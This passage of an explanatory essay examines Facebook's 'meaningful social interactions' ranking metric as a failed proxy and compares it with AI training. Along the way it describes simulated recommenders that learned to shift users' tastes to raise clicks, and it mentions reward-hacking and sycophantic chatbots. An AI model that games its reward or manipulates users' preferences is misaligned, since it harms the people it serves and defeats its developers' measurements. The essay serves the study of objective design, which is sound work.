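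Carroll and colleagues reduced the effect by penalizing the recommender for moving people away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen items at random. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, slightly below that of the short-term recommender, while the score based on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. But people often change their minds for good reasons, and the penalty would count some of those changes as harm.

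Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a political version. Their recommender offered each simulated user 30 articles in sequence, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side made users more interested in articles from their own side, a rule loosely based on research about polarization.

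The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them mainly left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. This order can bring more clicks overall. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. The eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing 30 left-wing articles from the start would bring 12. Centrist users didn't react to opposing articles in the simulation, and the recommender gave them what they already liked.

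A simple rule did about as well by recommending sources at random for the first ten articles, then sticking with whichever had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a reason for more concern, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though the simple rule offered similar rewards. The result is also mildly encouraging, since a company that chose the simple rule would have given up few clicks.

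They also offer a test for whether a recommender is exploiting its influence on users. It is doing so if the same system, trained in a world where nothing people see affects what they later like, would recommend something different. By this test, the 2018 feed probably wasn't exploiting its influence, because a model that forecasts whether Juan will comment on a post would rank posts for him in much the same way if his tastes could never change.

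These experiments weaken the contrast with AI training. In both simulations, the trained system found the exploit itself, without anyone having to write angrier posts. But neither is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the recommenders raised the engagement their designers had specified, though by a method the designers would have rejected. A feed built this way would resemble a reward-hacking chatbot more than MSI does, but it would be no closer than MSI to the agent that ran past the coin.

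### Selection can look ahead when the model doesn't

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment closer to what Facebook did, because its recommender only made predictions about the present. The researchers first used a much simpler game, in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. An agent that defects gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers trained agents to maximize only their score in the current round, and the agents learned to defect, as expected.

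Then they added an outer loop, training many agents side by side and periodically replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Now the agents often cooperated. An agent that had cooperated in the previous round started the next one a point ahead, so cooperators tended to have high scores when agents were chosen for copying. Selection therefore took the later effects of an agent's actions into account, even though each agent's own training still ignored them.

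They got a similar result with a simulated news service, whose recommenders had to predict which articles users would click on. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, users' interests shifted further, and the mix of people using the service changed faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; below that, the outer loop was associated with smaller shifts.

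Facebook's A/B tests resemble this outer loop. Suppose one version of the ranking makes people slightly more argumentative each week. It looks no better than the other versions in a one-day test, but by the end of a month-long test its users write more comments, MSI rises, and the team keeps it. The ranking models in that version still forecast only the next comment. A company could therefore select rankings that change its users without building a system that plans to do so, and without anyone on the team noticing.

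This is the most serious challenge to the view that a simple sort can't manipulate anyone. It is still an analogy, because the researchers built the changes in users' interests into their simulation, and no published Facebook test shows the same effect in real people. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that no recommender could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the simple game but worked poorly in the news simulation.

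### Do deployed feeds work this way?

Platforms use reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to build it into its systems, citing one company paper on a general reinforcement learning platform and another on controlling how often the company delivers a product. Carroll and colleagues list work by YouTube, Meta and others that led to significant gains on real products. These papers show that the techniques were available by 2022, but not that any live feed had learned to raise engagement by shifting people's tastes.

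Carroll and colleagues say that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured", and that they chose their set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentives. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their simulation highly abstracted. Real users have jobs, families and other sources of news, so a feed may have much less power over them than these programs had over simulated users represented by a few numbers.

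The best public evidence on Facebook itself is Meta's own description, in which the system still sorts posts by a score that combines many predictions. Meta says it combines them with the aim of making the app valuable to people in the long term, but that aim doesn't mean the software itself plans ahead. The description mainly covers posts from friends, Pages and groups that a user already follows, with much less detail on how Facebook picks posts from strangers.

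The generative recommenders of 2025 and 2026 use one large model to produce a list of items directly instead of scoring candidates one at a time. This design alone doesn't create an incentive to change people. A model trained to predict the next item a user will choose is still only predicting, however large it is. If a company then trained it by reinforcement learning on the user's engagement over several months, it would have the incentive seen in the simulations. Those experiments all predate the new systems, so they can't show whether any of these systems has acted on that incentive.

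A recommender can affect people without such an incentive. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-term recommender also shifted users' tastes, though by less. MSI may have made some people more argumentative without any part of the system being rewarded for the change or optimizing for it.

### Was the company the optimizer?

Another reply is that the goal lay in the larger system around the ranking software. Carvalho describes recommenders as selected to raise their metrics by "powerful optimization processes involving thousands of engineers". If the ranking software, the tests, the teams and the executives are treated as one system, that system had nearly everything the software alone lacked. It had goals, made plans and rejected changes that would have lowered the metric. It even considered appearances when setting the weight of an angry reaction.

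This larger system also resembled the agent in CoinRun in that it was still protecting its proxy a year after the ranking team had concluded that raising MSI no longer brought more visits. Shah and colleagues intend their definition for any learning system and base it on behaviour, so one could stretch it to cover an organization. But the behaviour would have to conflict with the intended goal, and Zuckerberg may have had reason to think that comments still kept existing users from leaving.

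Facebook differs from a trained AI system in where its goals came from. An AI system gets whatever goals it has, if any, from training on a reward. Facebook wanted users and revenue long before it had a formula for meaningful interactions, and it adopted the formula partly to get them. Unlike a neural network, Facebook also contained people who had their own aims and could act on them. Staff wrote memos about the ranking's effects on politics and argued with each other in the comments, and one former employee gave the documents to regulators and Congress.

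## What the case teaches about choosing an objective

Employees who objected to MSI also needed a replacement for it. People who have worked on ranking have since proposed several remedies, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects much of the public evidence on them. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and draws heavily on the leaked Facebook documents. Each remedy has some counterpart in AI training, though some counterparts work better than others.

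### Measure the target, and keep measuring it

The most obvious precaution is to check whether raising the proxy improves the target. Facebook did this at least once, in 2018, when it surveyed 100,000 people to compare MSI ranking with a six-month *holdout*, a group of users kept on the old version of a product. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the survey found no difference in general wellbeing.

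This survey is the most direct evidence on whether MSI did what the announcement promised, and it is known only through the leaks. It counts against Facebook's claim of a benefit and against the idea that the change made the average user miserable. If half the people surveyed were in each group, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, but a real benefit might have been smaller. Burke and Kraut found small gains associated with about 50 extra comments from close friends, so if the new ranking brought a typical user one extra comment, the expected gain would be about a fiftieth as large.

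In a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. The stated purpose of the change was to show people those who mattered to them, but its effects on whether they thought the feed did this were barely significant or not significant.

So Facebook had measured wellbeing, its target, within a year of the launch, and it kept MSI anyway. A measurement changes little unless someone has to act on it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways a company can use a metric: as a goal for a team or the whole company, in comparisons with a holdout over 6 to 12 months, in the one- or two-week tests used to decide whether to launch a feature, and in the ranking formula. Facebook used MSI in several of these ways, but no published document shows that it based decisions on wellbeing in any of them.

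Wellbeing surveys are too noisy for a two-week test, but they could inform decisions in a long holdout. Long tests can also give the opposite result from short ones. When Facebook removed many of its quality signals from some users' feeds, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for holdouts of 12 months or more, with published results and independent audits.

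Companies may reply that a measure as broad as wellbeing hardly ever changes. Ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing after months of healthier ranking. One platform at the workshop had more success with narrow targets, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. Loneliness and perceived support would have been reasonable narrow targets for MSI, since Kraut and Burke's evidence was most consistent on them.

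A holdout also can't detect changes in the supply of posts, because a party's followers see the same attacks whether or not they are in the holdout. To measure those changes, Facebook would have had to delay the new metric in whole countries. The 11 countries where it relied less on MSI would have made a poor comparison, because it had adopted that approach after losing users in India.

The counterpart in AI training is to score a system on something the reward doesn't contain. Recent evidence supports this well for tasks with right answers. The researchers who trained models on legal questions and on web searches noticed the damage because they counted correct answers separately from the reward. To measure a chatbot's effect on its users, a developer would have to keep some people on the old model for months and then survey both groups. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o episode mainly concern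 tests before launch.

### Add signals that the proxy misses

A survey about the past six months can't rank Juan's feed this morning. For that, a company needs signals that it has for every post. In *Ranking by engagement*, Cunningham, a former Facebook employee and the lead author of the workshop paper, shows how to weight two of them. Let e be predicted engagement, q a measure of quality (for instance, whether the headline is misleading), and r the outcome the company wants but can't observe for a single post. If the three are jointly normal and each is in standard deviations from its mean, the best forecast of r is

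[(ρ₁ − γρ₂) / (1 − γ²)] × e + [(ρ₂ − γρ₁) / (1 − γ²)] × q

where ρ₁ is the correlation between engagement and the outcome, ρ₂ the correlation between quality and the outcome, and γ the correlation between engagement and quality.

Suppose these correlations are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The weight on engagement is (0.4 + 0.06) / 0.91 = 0.51, and the weight on quality is (0.2 + 0.12) / 0.91 = 0.35. If engagement and quality were uncorrelated, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.2. They are higher because engaging posts tend to be lower in quality, so each signal's correlation with the outcome understates what it adds when the other is held fixed.

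The gain from using both signals is considerable. These are the averages, in standard deviations above the mean, for the top 1% of posts under each ranking:

| Ranked by | Engagement | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 2.7 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Quality alone | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Both, with weights 0.51 and 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In Cunningham's version, r is retention, meaning how much seeing a post adds to the chance that the user keeps coming back over the long run. The same algebra would work for wellbeing, but a company would then need to know how engagement and quality correlate with wellbeing, and those correlations could be very different. If engagement correlated with wellbeing at 0.05 and quality at 0.3, with γ unchanged, the weights would be 0.15 and 0.35. Engagement would lose about 70% of its weight, and Facebook could discover this only by measuring wellbeing.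 Even for retention, Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to estimate the best weights. Experiments can try only a few combinations, and ordinary usage data mix up the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it.

MSI assigned no points to dislikes, which turn out to be informative. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the small X in a post's corner, and added the predictions to the ranking, survey scores for "leads to useful political discussions" rose by 4.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

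Another candidate signal is the diversity of the people who engage. An internal study of comments in 2020 found that comments with engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality. The signal can mislead, because an argument about race under a BuzzFeed post also attracts people from both sides. Stray and colleagues tested a version designed to identify posts that supporters of both parties would find valuable, and by itself it had no significant effect on polarization.

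The main limit on this remedy is the company's choice of r. Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as clickbait, from what he calls sensitive content, including abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Demoting clickbait usually helps retention in the long run, but demoting sensitive content often hurts it. A company that fits its weights to retention will therefore tend to remove misleading headlines and keep the political quarrels, which were the main complaint about MSI. Platforms do penalize sensitive content and accept losing some users as a result, partly out of a sense of duty and partly because of advertisers, regulators and the press.

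AI developers already combine several rewards, and the results show that adding signals is no safeguard unless someone checks their weights against the target. The search model that was rewarded for citations and formatting got worse at answering, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was also added to existing rewards.

### Ask people

A comment doesn't show what its writer thought of the post, so platforms increasingly use surveys. They ask a random sample of users about one post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model on the answers to predict what other people would say about other posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. Random sampling removes one weakness of MSI, since someone who comments two hundred times a day is no more likely to be asked about a given post than anyone else who saw it.

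In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such predictions are rough, though, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predicted and actual answers both follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in predicted answers, but only 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 in actual answers.

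The company has extended the approach to video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys about users' interests, and claims gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. The fullest public account of such a system is *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta. They asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model using a month of data on each user's behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy who would return the next day, and adding the survey answer raised this to 83%.

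The researchers then trained a simpler model to predict the answers for every user and video. The ranking gave a boost to videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38, and left the rest alone. In a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, or three extra visits in 10,000, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. (The paper also describes these changes as percentage points, which would make little sense for visits.)

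These improvements are small but real, and users got fewer videos they disliked. But the survey asks about the company's target. Bakhshi and colleagues also tried asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, which is closer to the viewer's own interest, but this question didn't significantly improve predictions of who would return. A company that keeps whichever question best predicts retention would drop it. The researchers say their results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

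Users' answers can also be wrong. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time, and answers to most such questions closely track engagement. Wording also matters a great deal. Asking whether a post makes you angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham says platforms often try several wordings and keep the one that best matches their own internal measures of quality, which explains awkward questions like "is this good for the world?" When a company chooses the question this way, the survey results partly reflect the company's own opinion.

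Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, described a more ambitious plan, which came closer to ranking by the target than anything else proposed for Facebook. Academics from Berkeley, Toronto and other universities had agreed with Meta to survey consenting Facebook users repeatedly over three months, using an adapted version of an established scale of online social support. They would model how the answers depended on the contents of each person's feed, then repeat the experiment with posts that the model predicted would improve the answers.

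The second round is essential because the researchers could find out whether posts from friends made a difference only by changing the feed. In the first round, people with supportive friends would both see more posts from friends and report more support, whatever effect the feed had on them. The researchers wrote in a WIRED essay that the experiment had taken more than a year to design and that either side could still derail it. No results appear to have been published.

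RLHF already relies on asking people in AI training, and the evidence on sycophancy shows how that can go wrong. Thumbs-up clicks come only from users who choose to give them, and users click before they have acted on the advice. Random sampling would address the first problem. To address the second, a developer could ask people some weeks later whether the advice had helped, much as Stray and Hadfield planned to do for the feed. A man who quit his job because a chatbot encouraged him may answer differently by then. But Shapira and colleagues also found a preference for agreement in reward models trained on people's comparisons of responses, so better sampling wouldn't remove it.

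### Repair the formula as it fails

Facebook changed MSI many times. The documents that Cameron and colleagues and Metz describe include these repairs and proposals:

| What staff objected to | What they did or proposed |
|---|---|
| Engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments | Stop counting them in the metric |
| Angry reactions, worth 5 points at launch | Cut to 1.5 points, then to 0 around October 2020 |
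| Deleted comments and comments of one character | Filter them out, also around October 2020 |
| Stickers posted as comments | Discuss whether to reduce their weight |

The repairs were slow. In December 2019, more than a year after the memo on outrage, all the reactions still had the same weight.

The change to angry reactions attracted the most press attention, but it would have made a modest difference to the invented political post that scored 333 points at launch. Without points for its 40 angry faces, the post scores (10 + 900) × 0.3 = 273, still well ahead of the family photo's 190. Most of the political post's points came from comments, and angry comments still counted in full.

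Some repairs are also easy to get around. A filter for single-character comments would miss every "yes" from the repetitive accounts that Hindman and colleagues found. Meta's *Lowering distribution of problematic content* still lists engagement bait and repeatedly copied-and-pasted comments among the things the company demotes. Imperfect filters can still be useful, though. Email still works, even though providers have blocked spam for decades without ending it.

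Filters for bait, spam and deleted comments bring MSI closer to a count of real interactions, but not much closer to wellbeing, because two strangers who spend an evening insulting each other are really interacting. A company could patch the formula this way for ten years and still have a poor measure of wellbeing. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that the patched formula would almost certainly remain hackable as well, though in practice patching may be enough to make the worst exploits unrewarding.

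Fixes to a metric are more likely to help when staff judge them against something outside its formula. In 2019 Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether a comment they had just seen was high or low quality. Comments that scored well involved less bullying, and the models that predicted the answers reportedly performed well in languages other than English. Staff could use a survey like this to test a change to the weights before making it.

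When developers find that a model is exploiting its reward, they can add a penalty or train the reward model on new examples. Both help, but in Gao and colleagues' calculations each round of retraining adds less than the last, and a penalty works only on faults that the developer can recognize. The developer also has to find the exploit first, without complaints like those Facebook received from political parties.

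### Push less, or stop

A company can also accept that a proxy fails in some areas and stop using it there. Facebook did this in the spring of 2020, when it cut back downstream MSI for civic and health posts. In 2021 it removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they rank civic and health content.

There was good reason to single out these subjects, because several people at the workshop had found that engagement and quality were more negatively related for political and health posts than for others. Users seem to notice the difference too. In a 2022 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people looked at tweets from their own ranked timelines, and their desire to see more like them was 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

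But removing downstream MSI only from political posts requires recognizing them, and Facebook's classifier for civic content had poor coverage in many of the countries at risk of violence. To use invented figures, if the classifier catches 90% of political posts in the United States and 30% in Ethiopia, the old formula would still boost 100 of every 1,000 inflammatory political posts in the United States and 700 in Ethiopia. Facebook's plan for the *Big Levers* experiment therefore proposed removing downstream MSI from all posts. This also spares the company from judging individual posts, which the team thought would make the change easier to defend. However, it reduces engagement more, and Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the 2020 change if that meant a material loss of MSI.

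A platform that drops a proxy also needs something to replace it. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years. Iyer argued that ranking politics by engagement is itself a choice and turns politics into entertainment. He hoped platforms would reward better political content rather than simply show less of it. The experiments support this view. People whose feeds had no reshares ended up knowing less about the news, and adding credible news was one of the two changes that significantly reduced polarization in Stray and colleagues' study.

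AI developers limit how hard they optimize a proxy by stopping training early or by penalizing a model for moving too far from where it started. This can work when the true reward rises before it falls, but it is hard to know where to stop. A general limit on distance would not have kept the model trained on legal questions from going wrong, but regular checks against the 84 test questions would have. Developers can drop the proxy where they can check results directly, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. A conversation about a failing marriage has no known solution, so developers still use a reward model there.

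### Who should choose the target

Under all of these remedies, someone still has to decide what r stands for. At Facebook the company decided, and Cunningham says the leaders of such companies care most about long-run retention. Stray and Hadfield wanted to show that a platform could rank by any survey measure. They deliberately didn't propose a replacement, and said there was no consensus on which measure to use or how to balance competing goals.

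One answer is to let users choose for themselves. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. People who filled in settings by hand showed no clear preference for the result. Few people would do either outside a study. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use their ranking controls. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Whoever sets the default therefore chooses for most people, even when a platform offers many controls.

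Users also can't choose on behalf of people outside the platform. A user can choose a calmer feed, but that setting doesn't affect how political parties in their country campaign. The public should have a say in that part of the objective, but it can't debate a metric it doesn't know about. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to disclose the internal metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommender systems. Under such a rule, Facebook would have had to disclose in 2018 that it was judging its News Feed team by a count of comments and reactions.

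Disclosing the formula can help political parties plan their posts around it, because they would know that a comment is worth thirty likes. But by April 2019, European parties had worked out what the ranking rewarded, without seeing the formula. The researchers who could have tested whether the comments it rewarded did anyone any good had to wait for the leak in 2021.
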